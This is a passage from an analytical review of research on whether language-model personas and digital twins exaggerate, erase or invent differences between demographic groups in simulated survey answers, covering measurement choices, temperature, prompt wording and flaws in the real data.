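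By these measures, the gaps between groups are too large. The spread within each group is probably also too small, at least on some questions. The question about confidence in banks has only three possible answers, which limits how far apart the groups' averages can move, so a rise from 1.5 to 67 percent almost certainly requires more agreement within each group.

The typical figures are less reliable than the extreme ones, because the study used many thousands of real respondents but only about 100 simulated ones per question. Small samples inflate both measures. If 100 personas fall into seven political categories and their answers have nothing to do with politics, politics will still appear to explain about 6 percent of the variation by chance, which is as large as many of the medians in the table. Small samples inflate the distance between the highest and lowest group even more. With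 14 personas in each category and opinion evenly divided, chance would typically put the top and bottom categories about 35 points apart. The confidence intervals don't correct for this, because they come from resampling the same personas.

The extreme cases, 67 percent of the variation and a gap of 74 points, are too large to plausibly be due to chance. But "two- to fourfold" is probably too high an estimate of how much these models exaggerate a typical gap. The American medians also come from just three questions (happiness, gender roles and confidence in banks), because the index needs answers ordered from low to high. For the other seven, the researchers used a measure of association that works for unordered answers. Across all ten, Sonnet's excess was statistically clear in 22 of 40 combinations, a much weaker result than the bank example suggests.

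The single-answer prompt is a further difficulty because it asks the model for one best guess about "this specific person". *The Limits of Simulated Societies* calculated that even an ideal guesser's answers vary less than real ones, so some excess in variance explained is to be expected. That doesn't mean the models guessed well. The paper compared them with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with a similar profile. On the American survey, the best model only equalled the table, which was right about 59 percent of the time. On the international survey, the models' single answers were right 17 to 25 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the table, which an ideal guesser would have matched.

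The researchers call the simulated population a caricature, but some of its errors do not exaggerate a true difference between groups, because Sonnet ranked the wrong group highest. This happened in half of the American comparisons and 72 percent of the international ones. Chance also contributes to these errors, and they matter little where several groups are nearly tied.

*Answering the persona, not the person* finds a clearer case of caricature in the strict sense. Apart from overall shifts in level, the models' answers for each demographic profile follow the real average for people with that profile. The personal values included in the profiles had an especially strong influence on the answers. But the study found both kinds of exaggeration: the differences between profiles are too wide, and repeated answers from one profile vary far less than the answers of real people who share it.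 The paper describes the models as applying a consistent rule to a few key cues, and recommends that researchers present such answers as simulations of what a persona would be expected to think, not as replacements for individual respondents.

### Exaggeration in digital twins

Smith reports that the Pew Research Center's digital twins of its own panel members estimated the public mood poorly and made especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. This happened even though a digital twin should be harder to caricature, since its prompt describes a real person and gives the model more information than a label does.

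Large errors alone are not evidence of caricature, because a model could also be wrong about Republicans by making them too moderate. The Pew study's more relevant findings are that the twins tended to exaggerate the gaps between demographic groups and understated the spread of opinion by portraying some answers as nearly universal, as Smith also reports. Pew has a stake in this result because it runs opinion polls and holds that measuring public opinion requires speaking to the public, but it also has some of the best data for checking the result.

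These two findings must come largely from different questions, because a near-universal answer leaves almost no room for a large gap between groups. Suppose 97 percent of the twins give the same answer. Even if every dissenter belongs to one group that makes up a quarter of the sample, 88 percent of that group still agrees, so it differs from everybody else by at most 12 points. The same model can therefore exaggerate partisan division on one question and show a consensus that doesn't exist on another.

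*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* compared people with their digital twins on 164 outcomes in the 19 studies whose average correlation was only .20. Random answers would also correlate weakly with real ones, so that correlation alone doesn't show caricature. But two of the five distortions the researchers identify, stereotyping and insufficient individuation, do bear on the question. Either can occur without the other. Twins of young and old people might differ too much on average while each group still contained plenty of variety, or all the twins might give similar answers whatever their age. In the terms used here, stereotyping mainly means gaps that are too large and insufficient individuation means too little spread, so this study also points to both.

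The same paper mentions proposals for twins that would negotiate, work or even date on a person's behalf. An exaggerated group average in a poll misinforms the poll's readers, but a stereotyped twin negotiating for someone could accept terms that suit a typical member of the group and not that person.

### Opinions that fit together too neatly

The studies so far score one question at a time. Barrie and Cerina looked at how closely opinions on different questions go together, which political scientists call constraint. Belief systems are tightly constrained when a person's view on gun permits, for example, reveals a lot about their view on abortion, and loose when it reveals little.

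The researchers measured constraint in two ways across 52 items from the General Social Survey. The first measure is the largest share of the variation in all the answers that a single scale, such as a line from left to right, can account for. The second summarises how strongly all the items depend on one another at once. Personas from the 28 models had substantially more constraint than real people on both measures. The models also gave too much weight to the main dimension of disagreement and lacked secondary ones. For example, real people who agree about taxes may still divide over religion in ways that have little to do with left and right, and such patterns tend to be missing from the personas' answers.

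Exaggerated group differences alone could produce this result. Holding the persona's traits constant reduced constraint far more in the models than in people, which suggests that much of the correlation between the models' opinions comes from the demographic description. But the study measures correlations, which depend on the size of group gaps relative to the spread within groups, so it can't show whether the models exaggerate the gaps or understate the spread.

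In an invented example, members of two equally sized parties give their views on two policies. True support for each policy is 66 percent in one party and 34 percent in the other, and within a party, a person's view of one policy is unrelated to their view of the other. Party then explains about 10 percent of the variation in each answer. If a model raises the 66 percent to 89 and lowers the 34 percent to 11, party explains about 60 percent. This rise is similar to the one for gender roles in *When Synthetic Users Fail*.

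| | Real people | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Overall support for each policy | 50% | 50% |
| Correlation between the two opinions | .10 | .61 |
| Support one policy but not the other | 45% | 20% |

The simulated poll gets the overall result for both policies exactly right, but more than half of the people with mixed views have disappeared.

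## The view that personas erase or invent group differences

Several recent studies find that persona answers often fail to reproduce even the direction of a group difference, which a caricature would get right. Groups that disagree in real life give the same answers in simulation or have their positions reversed, and sometimes a model produces a strong difference where real people show almost none. If such errors are common, people who think personas are accurate and people who think they are caricatures both overestimate models' knowledge of groups.

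### Gaps that shrink, vanish or reverse

Wang, Shan and Ku give the most detailed evidence of shrinkage, the opposite of the exaggeration found in Smith's report for Pew and in *When Synthetic Users Fail*. They simulated real Americans' answers to 63 questions from a 2019 Pew survey on economic inequality and 27 from the American part of a 2023 international survey on national identity. For each question, a model received the respondent's demographic profile and eight of that person's answers to other questions. Eleven open-weight models answered both surveys, and three commercial models answered the Pew questions.

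For comparison, the researchers trained a simple logistic regression model on other respondents' answers to each question. It made its predictions from the same profile and eight answers.

The two surveys contained about 2,500 real group gaps of at least 5 points. In both surveys, the median language model's gaps were typically about a fifth of the real size, an exaggeration ratio of 0.21. The open-weight models missed 55 percent of the differences, while the regression missed 19 percent. For example, White respondents were 20 points more likely than Black respondents to say that reducing inequality should not be a federal priority. Seven of the eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other, while the regression predicted a 17-point gap.

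The errors depended on the kind of question. Wang, Shan and Ku divided the Pew questions into those about people's circumstances, such as debts and savings, and those about attitudes, such as what the government should provide. The median model reproduced 76 percent of the differences in circumstances but only 22 percent of the differences in attitudes. The regression reproduced 92 percent for circumstances and 77 percent for attitudes. Among real differences of at least 20 points, the median model still reproduced 92 percent for circumstances and 34 percent for attitudes, so smaller gaps in attitudes don't explain the result. The researchers suggest that circumstances follow closely from income, age and education, while people who share those traits disagree widely about politics.

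The models did worst on religion and ethnic origin. For religious groups in the Pew survey, the median model kept 63 percent of the size of a typical gap in circumstances and none of a typical gap in attitudes. In the national identity survey, gaps by ethnic origin almost disappeared, with a ratio of 0.01. When the models showed a clear difference where a real gap existed, it was in the wrong direction about one time in nine overall. This happened about a quarter of the time for religion in the Pew survey and almost half the time for ethnic origin.

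Some of these reversals look like false stereotypes. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but in seven of the eleven models, atheists were more likely to say so. Americans of Mexican origin were more likely than those of English origin to consider American ancestry important for being truly American, but six models reversed this difference. The regression did not reverse any of the differences by ethnic origin, so the respondents' own answers probably did not cause this error. The models may have learned it from their training text.

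A defender of the accurate-knowledge view can reply that the median hides large differences between models. The table shows results for the Pew survey. The number in an open-weight model's name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values set during training.

| Model | Reproduced | Missed | Reversed | Median exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 30% | 45% | 25% | 0.02 |
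| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 47% | 10% | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 42% | 54% | 4% | 0.21 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 59% | 41% | 1% | 0.64 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60% | 38% | 2% | 0.85 |
| Regression | 82% | 18% | 0% | 0.74 |

Reversals occur mostly in the smaller models. OLMo 3 7B reversed a quarter of the real differences, while GPT-6.1 Terra reversed about 1 percent. Gemma 4 31B's typical gap was closer to the real size than the regression's. But Gemma reproduced far fewer differences than the regression did, so some of its gaps must have been about right or too large while many others were close to zero. A better model may therefore get the typical size of gaps right before it can predict which questions divide which groups.

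Average error can fall even as these mistakes become more common. Adding the demographic profile to the eight answers reduced Llama 3.1 8B's average error on the Pew gaps by 1.9 points but raised the number of reversed differences by 104.

The comparison with the language models also somewhat favors the regression, because it learned from other people's answers to the question it was predicting, and no such answers exist for a new question. The profiles also left out political party, which some of the most successful simulations relied on. The study therefore provides strong evidence about religion, age and income, but little about how well the same models would simulate Republicans and Democrats.

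### The regrouping test

Rich and poor digital twins may answer differently because of the income stated in the profile or because of the earlier answers that rich and poor people gave. Wang, Shan and Ku separate these causes with a regrouping test, which pairs each respondent's eight answers with another respondent's profile. If a difference appears when the researchers sort the predictions by the profile in the prompt, but not when they sort them by the respondents' true groups, it must come from the profile.

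For example, people with incomes of $100,000 or more were 45 percentage points more likely to own stocks or similar investments outside a retirement account than people earning $30,000 to $50,000. The gap in the median model's predictions was 51 points when the researchers sorted them by the income in the prompt, but 2 points when they sorted them by the respondents' real incomes.

| Share of real differences reproduced | Pew survey | National identity survey |
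|---|---|---|
| Shuffled profiles, sorted by profile shown | 36% | 25% |
| Shuffled profiles, sorted by true group | 12% | 12% |
| No profile in the prompt, sorted by the shuffled profiles | about 1% | about 1% |

The last row is a control. Its predictions came from prompts with no profile, so it shows how many differences appear by chance. Most of the models' group differences therefore came from the label. In the Pew survey, adding somebody else's profile to the eight answers also reduced the share of differences between true groups that the median model reproduced, from 23 percent to 12 percent.

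Companies and researchers often validate synthetic respondents by checking whether they reproduce known group differences. A model can pass this check without using anything personal in the prompt. If it always answers as a typical high earner when the profile states a high income, its rich and poor twins will differ in savings much as real people do. Seven of the models were also tested without the person's earlier answers in the prompt. With the profile alone, they reproduced 40 percent of the group differences in the Pew survey, and adding the eight earlier answers raised this only to 42 percent.

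Such a panel could look sound if the check covers mostly savings and debts. With shuffled profiles sorted by the label, the median model reproduced 64 percent of the differences in circumstances but only 17 percent of those in attitudes. The label is a poor guide to attitudes, so a twin most needs the person's own answers on those questions.

A defender of the accurate-knowledge view can fairly reply that following the label is not an error in itself. A persona built from a bare label has nothing else to go on, and the view holds that models know what such labels imply. If a prompt states an income of over $100,000 while the earlier answers only hint at money trouble, a sensible reader would also believe the stated income. The regression followed the shuffled labels too, though it relied more on the respondents' own answers. It reproduced 27 percent of the differences between true groups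 in the Pew survey, but in the national identity survey it reproduced 15 percent, only slightly above the median model's 12 percent.

The test therefore shows where a difference came from, but not whether it is correct. It raises the most concern about digital twins, because their users expect answers specific to an individual and may be getting a group average.

### Group labels that do not improve the answer

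In Ratto's tests, the models' answers for each group were less accurate than the survey's average answer, which ignores groups altogether. Naming a group should at least improve on that average. The models also rarely reproduced which groups differ most.

The models understated differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others. On specific questions, they erased differences in access to services and other lived experience but exaggerated differences by education, sex and race. This seems at odds with Wang, Shan and Ku's finding that differences in circumstances mostly survive. Perhaps income is a good predictor of whether people own stocks but a much weaker predictor of whether they can get the services they need.

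Ratto also found that different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. If every model had learned the same widespread stereotype, their errors should mostly agree. Errors that differ between models look more like noise, or like side effects of how each company trained its model. Averaging several models' answers might cancel some of these errors.

In the models' defence, *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) gives them the same true average that Ratto's benchmark started from, and adds the model's gap to it:

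$$\text{estimate}=\text{real overall result}+(\text{model's group answer}-\text{model's answer for everyone})$$

Suppose that 50 percent of the public supports a policy, and a model estimates support at 65 percent overall and 70 percent among retired people. The model's figure for retired people may be far too high, but adding its 5-point gap to the actual 50 percent gives an estimate of 55 percent for that group.

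The researchers tried this on 113 questions from recent polls that reported results for each party group. They expressed accuracy as a number of real respondents, so an estimate worth 50 is as accurate as a poll of 50 group members. The overall result alone was worth 11. Party members simulated by GPT and Claude models were worth 8 to 35, so at least one model did worse than the overall result, as Ratto found. Adding the models' gaps to the overall result raised the range to 16 to 99. When a group is evenly split, the standard error is about 12 percentage points for an estimate worth 16 and 5 for one worth 99, compared with 15 for the overall result alone.

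The gaps these models produce between parties therefore contain real information. Personas may add less for other groups. Across twenty demographic and political groups in the General Social Survey, the overall result alone estimated a group's answers as well as a sample of 36 of its members would.

*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) offers some evidence that personas can reproduce group differences other than those between political parties. It compared real and simulated averages by age and education and found that the models recovered a substantial part of the pattern, although the gaps between groups were not always the right size. Each comparison included only a few age and education groups, so a high correlation alone would prove little.

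A detailed persona may also change very little. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni, 2026) compared two open-weight models with more than 70,000 answers from American participants in the World Values Survey. Adding a persona brought no clear overall improvement and often made the models' answers worse. Answers to most questions hardly changed, while a few questions and some underrepresented groups accounted for a disproportionate share of the distortion. Ratto likewise found larger errors for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for ethnic minorities. Part of this pattern may arise because surveys measure small groups less precisely, but that probably doesn't explain the errors for large groups such as people with less education.

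*DOCKET* (2026) examined longer texts, comparing model-written comments on proposed US federal regulations with comments from the public. Telling a model which group to speak for had very little effect, and its comments agreed most with those from government and industry. Real commenters concentrated on a few provisions of each rule, while the models spread their points almost evenly.

This is the opposite of the result in *CoMPosT*, where a label could dominate the whole answer. *DOCKET* suggests that the formal language of these comments narrows what a model writes, and that training text contains more realistic examples of how these groups answer surveys. A defender can accept both explanations and still claim that models have learned how groups respond to ordinary poll questions.

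### Differences that real people do not show

Wang, Shan and Ku scored only gaps that exist among real people, so their results can't show how often models invent one. Zhao and colleagues tested for invented gaps by choosing a subject on which groups barely differ. They used four inkblots and eight pieces of abstract art. For each image, people named three objects, three concepts and one feeling that came to mind. Other participants predicted the answers of two opposed groups, such as Republicans and Democrats or morning people and night people. GPT-4o mini and a small Llama model did both tasks, answering as a member of each group and predicting its members' answers.

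To measure how much the groups' answers differed, the researchers gave each list of seven associations to a language model and had it guess which of the two groups the list came from. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The table gives the results with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

| Whose answers | Politics | Gender | Personality | City or country | Morning or night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
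| People, answering for themselves | 49% | 54% | 60% | 51% | 52% |
| People, predicting groups | 65% | 75% | 77% | 75% | 78% |
| GPT-4o mini, as a member | 51% | 51% | 77% | 56% | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini, predicting groups | 90.4% | 84.9% | 99.9% | 95.4% | 97.0% |

Real Republicans and Democrats saw much the same things in the images, but GPT-4o mini's predictions for the two parties were easy to tell apart. For introverts and extroverts, the judge was right 99.9 percent of the time. Zhao and colleagues call this stereotype hallucination, because the predicted differences don't exaggerate any difference that people in those groups reported. Bordalo and colleagues' theory can't explain this result, because their formula gives identical stereotypes to groups with identical traits.

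The experiment also complicates the advice to ask a model directly about a group instead of having it answer in character. GPT-4o mini correctly showed almost no difference when it answered as a Republican or a Democrat, but it invented one when it was asked to predict how each group would answer.

A defender can cite the number of predictors as well as the instructions, which told both models and people that the groups differed. The human predictions for each pair of groups came from 300 people, whose stereotypes may conflict and become less distinct when combined, while each model answered the same prompt 80 times per image. One person who answered 80 times might also be very consistent.

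Using a language model as the judge favours other language models. The judge detects differences that fit patterns it has learned, so its accuracy would be near chance on a real difference that didn't fit them. Zhao and colleagues also compared the answers by shared words and similarity of meaning, and again found little difference between real groups, which weakens this objection.

The claim that the invented stereotypes persisted after fine-tuning rests on an experiment that used prompting, not retraining. GPT-4o mini received a participant's real associations for three images and predicted the same person's associations for a fourth. These were first-order answers, not predictions about groups. The model correctly showed little difference between groups, but made individuals too similar to one another. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether real data would stop a model from inventing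 stereotypes when it predicts a group's answers.

### Outsiders' views in a member's voice

A persona might also express what people outside its group think the group is like. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, call this misportrayal. They trace it to the training text, which seldom identifies its author's group. For example, a text that mentions a blind person may well have a sighted author, so a model trained on such text may learn how sighted people imagine blindness.

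The researchers tested this with 3,200 participants and 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. For each identity, 100 members answered open-ended questions as themselves, and 100 outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, then answered as members. They used six measures to check whether each model's answers were closer to the members' or the outsiders', which gave 24 comparisons per question.

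When asked what it is like to belong to the group in America today, the White persona was significantly closer to outsiders in 23 of 24 comparisons, the persona with impaired vision in 18, and the non-binary persona in 16. Two political questions gave 48 comparisons for each identity. The non-binary persona was closer to outsiders in 32 of them, and the personas with impaired vision and from Generation Z in 27 each, but the White persona in only 15. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4's persona with impaired vision mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border.

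The effect did not appear when models judged whether a message was offensive or rewrote a text more positively, because identity made little difference in those tasks. Using a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "a Black man" often brought the answers closer to those of real Black men, though not with every model. This fits Lutz and colleagues' hypothesis that explicit labels call up stereotypes more readily than names do.

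Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also report "flattening", or too little variety within a group. Across 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five possible ratings. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, did not solve this. GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

The evidence for misportrayal is less clear than the counts suggest. The six measures score the same texts, so the 24 comparisons are not independent. More importantly, members' and outsiders' answers often did not differ significantly. In those cases a model's answer can be slightly closer to the outsiders' and still close to the members'. Outsiders can also be right, as the research on human stereotypes shows. The models are now three years old, but Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson expected the problem to persist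 in newer ones trained the same way.

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, take the defence further by setting out conditions under which a language model can estimate a group's collective judgment better than human annotators can, including annotators from the group itself. This is plausible because a member knows their own opinion but may be a poor judge of the group's average. The defence works well for tasks such as estimating how many women would find a message offensive. It doesn't help when a researcher wants members' own accounts of, for example, what it is like to be blind in America, because an average judgment can't replace them.

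## Why studies of the same question reach opposite results

The Pew Research Center's digital twins of its panel members tended to exaggerate the gaps between groups. Wang and colleagues simulated members of the same American panel, also from their profiles and earlier answers, but the typical gap was about a fifth of its real size. The two projects used different models and questions, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. But differences in how researchers prompt a model, read its answers and score them can also make the same knowledge look exaggerated in one study and understated in another.

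### Measures that disagree about the same output

The share of variance that group membership explains can rise even while the gaps between groups shrink. In the earlier example of two groups that differ by 0.3 on a five-point scale, group membership explained 1.8 percent of the variance. If a model halves the gap to 0.15 but narrows the standard deviation within each group from 1.1 to 0.3, that share rises to 5.9 percent. Papers will therefore describe the same model as stereotyping if they report variance explained, but as shrinking group differences if they report gaps.

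Models can get the differences between groups roughly right even when they get the spread of answers wrong. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) found that models narrow the spread of well-being but largely preserve its links to social and economic position. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of Lithuanian employees and changed one trait at a time. Switching between manager and non-manager moved the answers by 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46. But a simulated employee's answers to the whole questionnaire had a standard deviation of 0.79, compared with 1.19 for a real employee.

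Results also depend on how a study summarises the gaps when it compares more than two groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* compares the highest group with the lowest, while Wang and colleagues take the median over pairs of groups.

| Share saying yes | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 40% | 45% | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| Model | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 90% |

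The gap between the lowest and highest groups is 20 points among real people and 40 in the model, an exaggeration ratio of 2. But the model shows no gap in six of the ten pairs of groups, so the median ratio is 0. A model with one strong stereotype and no knowledge of the other groups would produce figures like these.

The two studies also differed in which groups they compared. Wang and colleagues left out groups that agree, while *When Synthetic Users Fail* included them. In up to 41 percent of its international comparisons, the model's groups were at least 25 points apart when the real groups differed by 10 or less. Chance explains part of that figure and part of the study's typical gaps.

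### One answer or every probability

The temperature setting links a model's single answers to its probabilities for every option. If $p_a$ is the model's probability for answer $a$ at a temperature of 1, then at temperature $T$ it becomes

$$p_a(T)=\frac{p_a^{1/T}}{\sum_b p_b^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of $T = 1$, the average of many sampled answers matches the average computed from the model's full probabilities, apart from some sampling noise. As $T$ approaches 0, the model always gives its most likely answer, so its answers no longer vary.

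Temperature changes the gaps between groups as well as the spread within them. Suppose a model's probabilities are exactly right on two questions. On the first, 80 percent of one group and 70 percent of another say yes. On the second, 55 and 45 percent do, so both real gaps are 10 points.

| Temperature | Gap on the first question | Gap on the second question |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0 points | 100 points |
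| 0.5 | 10 points | 20 points |
| 1 | 10 points | 10 points |
| 2 | 6 points | 5 points |

A model with perfect knowledge can therefore erase one difference and turn another into total opposition by always giving its most likely answer. A prompt that asks for one best guess has much the same effect. This may explain a good part of the conflict between studies, because party differences are often of the second kind. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) examined questions on which the majority answers of Democrats and Republicans lie on opposite sides of the scale, and found that the full distributions of answers were similar on many of them.

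Reading the probabilities doesn't always help, because some models behave as if their temperature were already near 0. Lutz and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B put a probability above 0.999 on a single survey answer in 88 percent of cases. It was good at identifying the majority opinion, but its distributions were further from the real ones than random answers were.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, tested how much of the error a better temperature can remove. They compared earlier and later training stages of eight small open models. At each stage, they measured responsiveness, meaning how far the answers move when the prompt changes a persona's age or sex. They also measured how well the answers matched real groups' answers to two-option Pew questions.

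The most responsive version had always been further trained to follow instructions. In six of the eight comparisons, choosing it gave a worse fit to real people than choosing the version that had fitted best on other questions. In a wider test with eleven kinds of group, the extra loss reached 1.41 nats. (A nat is a unit of prediction error, and guessing 50–50 on every question gives a loss of only 0.69.) The further training changes many things at once, so these results don't show that responsiveness itself causes a poor fit.

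The researchers then fitted one temperature to each version, using real answers to other questions. The extra loss fell to 0.005 nats or less in all eight comparisons, so most of it had come from overconfidence. Real answers to 32 questions were enough to find a good temperature.

However, changing the temperature cannot correct the order of two groups. If a model gives married people a higher probability of saying yes than single people, the formula keeps that order at every temperature. Zhou and colleagues checked the direction of 141 real differences by religious attendance, marital status, volunteering and whether people live in a metropolitan area. The seven models got 57 to 70 percent of the directions right, and three did not clearly beat guessing. By comparison, the directions in one half of the human respondents matched those in the other half 95 percent of the time. The versions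 without the later training scored about as badly as the models with it, at 54 to 70 percent, so that training did not create the problem.

Scoring can therefore explain much of the disagreement about the size of gaps between groups, but not the cases where a model gets the direction of a gap wrong. Those errors are the best evidence for the view that personas erase or invent differences, although the models that made them are far smaller than the leading ones.

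### How the prompt names the group

Lutz and colleagues tested their nine types of prompt on five open models. The models wrote self-descriptions and social media biographies for each of 15 groups defined by race and gender. The researchers counted "marked words", which are significantly more common in texts for one group than in texts for White or male personas. Texts for Black personas often included "resilience" and "strength", and texts for most non-White personas often included "heritage" or "culture".

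Prompts that used a name or a mock interview produced the fewest marked words in every model. They also reduced another kind of stereotyping, in which Hispanic personas replied to English prompts in a different language. Gemma-3-27B did this in 70 percent of its self-descriptions when told to "think of" a Hispanic person, but never when the same label appeared in an interview.

On survey questions, the prompt made less difference. Lutz and colleagues measured how far each distribution of answers would have to shift to match the real one. For OLMo-2-7B, the most accurate of the five models, the average distance was 0.14 with a direct label and 0.12 with the label in an interview, compared with 0.25 for random answers. With a name, it was 0.14 in every format. So a name made this model's writing less stereotyped but didn't make its survey answers more accurate. Models can also misread names.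 Given a surname common among Black Americans, one model described a history enthusiast from Paris.

Even the grammatical person of the prompt affects the results. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee and colleagues mostly told ChatGPT "You are a…". When they switched to "I am a…", the personas exaggerated political polarisation less, but their average error grew. Two studies comparing these prompts would therefore reach opposite conclusions about which is better if one measured polarisation and the other measured average error.

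Findings from one prompt wording may not hold for another. Zhou and colleagues measured how strongly each trait affected a model's answers, then reworded the prompt. In all six models tested, measurements from the original wording predicted the effects under the new wording less well than fresh measurements did.

### What else the prompt reveals

A group label has more influence when it is the only detail in a persona. Zhou and colleagues added single traits to long, detailed profiles or changed a single field in them. In models without the later training, a trait in such a profile had only 2 to 10 percent of the effect it had alone. This may help explain why *CoMPosT*, which used bare labels, found that identity could dominate an answer, while Wang and colleagues found almost no difference by ethnic origin when it was one of fifteen fields.

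How much a profile adds to a person's earlier answers depends on whether the study measures group differences or individual predictions. In Wang and colleagues' Pew data, adding the profile nearly doubled the share of group differences that the models reproduced, but it reduced their error in predicting individuals by only 3 percent.

Assigning each respondent a stranger's profile changed the open models' estimates of overall public opinion about as much as assigning the right one. A study can therefore find that personas improve estimates of a poll's overall result even when the model has learned nothing true about which people hold which opinions.

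### Which questions and which groups

The models' errors also vary by topic. The models reproduce most group differences in debts and savings but far fewer in attitudes, and one model's predictions about inkblots showed differences that real groups did not have. A study's average result therefore depends heavily on its mix of questions.

Accuracy varies widely even within politics. Ku, Liu and Hsu (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, had three open models predict answers to a 2024 Taiwanese election survey. The models were right 67 percent of the time on partisan attitudes but only 23 percent on sovereignty. On questions they had not seen, they averaged 52 percent, within 6 points of a conventional statistical model trained on real answers from the same population. The conventional model's predictions also varied too little, as happens when a model gives only its single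 best guess.

Results also depend on which groups a study compares. Bisbee and colleagues found that ChatGPT reproduced the effect of ideology on people's feelings towards social groups fairly well, but often got the effects of age, race or income wrong. Zhou and colleagues' low scores for direction also came from groups other than the parties, such as volunteers and married people.

### Results that change with the model and the settings

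Bisbee and colleagues also found early evidence that results might not last. They ran the same prompt on ChatGPT in April, June and July of 2023. The June answers closely resembled the April ones, but by July, after an update to the model, the coldest ratings had become warmer and the warmest somewhat cooler. Repeating the study in July with the same prompt would therefore have produced less extreme personas.

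Their most serious finding concerned the links between traits and opinions. Of the regression coefficients that differed significantly from the human ones, 32 percent had the opposite sign, or about 15 percent of all coefficients. A researcher might conclude, for example, that a group feels colder towards immigrants than others do when it feels warmer.

Newer studies find similar problems. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title using the 2024 wave of the same election survey. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested whether simulated employees could stand in for real ones in an analysis. A statistical model trained on the simulated answers predicted real people worse than guessing the average would, while one trained on real answers explained 28 percent of the variation. The simulated answers usually showed relationships in the right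 direction, a better result than Bisbee and colleagues found, but they also produced four significant chains of cause and effect that the human data did not show.

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much the settings alone can change a result. He simulated 85 people who had completed two questionnaires, one on whether people get what they deserve and one on their gut feelings about Black and White Americans. Scores on the two questionnaires correlated at .26 in the human data. Cummins tried 252 combinations of model, temperature, demographic detail and questionnaire layout, and the simulated correlations ranged from −.40 to .78. The most accurate setup, which used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1, gave .24. Raising the temperature to 1.5 gave −.18, and lowering it to 0.5 gave zero.

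He then ran 66 versions of an analysis from *Out of One, Many*, the study that made the case for algorithmic fidelity. The match between the human and simulated patterns of association ranged from .23 to .84, and a researcher could reasonably have published either figure.

### Problems with the real data

Some of the error in these comparisons comes from the small human sample. Cummins split his 85 people into random halves and used one half to estimate the correlation in the other. The median error was .24, almost the same as the models' .26. The study can therefore show that settings matter, but not that the models are worse than another small sample of humans.

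Small groups make this problem worse. If opinion is evenly divided, the measured gap between two groups of 30 people each has a standard error of 13 percentage points. In the Lithuanian survey of 263 people, 81 percent of the group comparisons had too few respondents to detect a small difference reliably. An apparent error by the model could then come from sampling error in the survey.

Researchers can exclude small groups, as Zhou and colleagues did in their main test by requiring at least 100 respondents per group. But then the results don't cover the people whom models may portray worst. In Lutz and colleagues' study, models given nonbinary or Middle Eastern personas wrote some of the most stereotyped texts, but the study's survey data did not identify either group. Bisbee and colleagues found especially extreme answers from Black Republican personas, and ordinary American surveys include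 few Black Republicans.

Broad groups are easier to measure but can hide the difference being studied. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* compares evangelical Protestants with "all others", which combines Catholics and atheists even though their views can differ widely, as they do on pensions. Models can also miss differences within a broad group. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Chuyao Wang, 2026) bases that conclusion on European survey data. Such a model could look accurate in a study that compares only national averages.

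People may also hide unpopular opinions from a survey. Suppose 40 percent of one group and 20 percent of another hold such a view, but a quarter of the first group's holders deny it. The survey finds 30 and 20 percent, a gap of 10 points. A model that had learned the true figures from anonymous posts would show a gap of 20 points, so its exaggeration ratio would be 2 even though it was right.

The bias can also run the other way, because companies train models to avoid hostile statements. Bisbee and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason the coldest ratings disappeared in July. Factorial survey experiments may help separate private opinions from socially acceptable answers. They ask people to judge invented cases whose traits vary at random, so that no single answer openly reveals a prejudice. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) uses this design to compare people and language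 models. But nobody has a perfect record of private opinion, so critics and defenders can both cite this bias with little risk of being proved wrong.

Models may have memorised the answers to old surveys. Zhou and colleagues, Lutz and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all used OpinionQA, a collection that includes 1,498 questions Pew asked between 2017 and 2021. Lutz and colleagues doubt that memorisation affected their results, because none of their models matched the survey especially well. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested for memorisation by checking whether models could recite the questions word for word. The models recited at most 4.7 percent of items, and those that recited more did not score higher. However, this test could miss a model that had memorised a poll's result but not its exact wording.

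Opinions change, so a model that correctly describes retired people in 2026 will make errors on a survey from 2019. Bisbee and colleagues put the year in the prompt for this reason, but a date alone may not stop later information from affecting the model's answers.

### A study that would settle the matter

A better study would ask the same models the same questions about the same groups, and deliberately vary everything else. It would cover partisan issues, living conditions, attitudes that divide people by religion or age, and questions on which the groups probably agree. Within each kind, some questions should divide people and others should not, as in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, which selects questions by how much people's answers vary.

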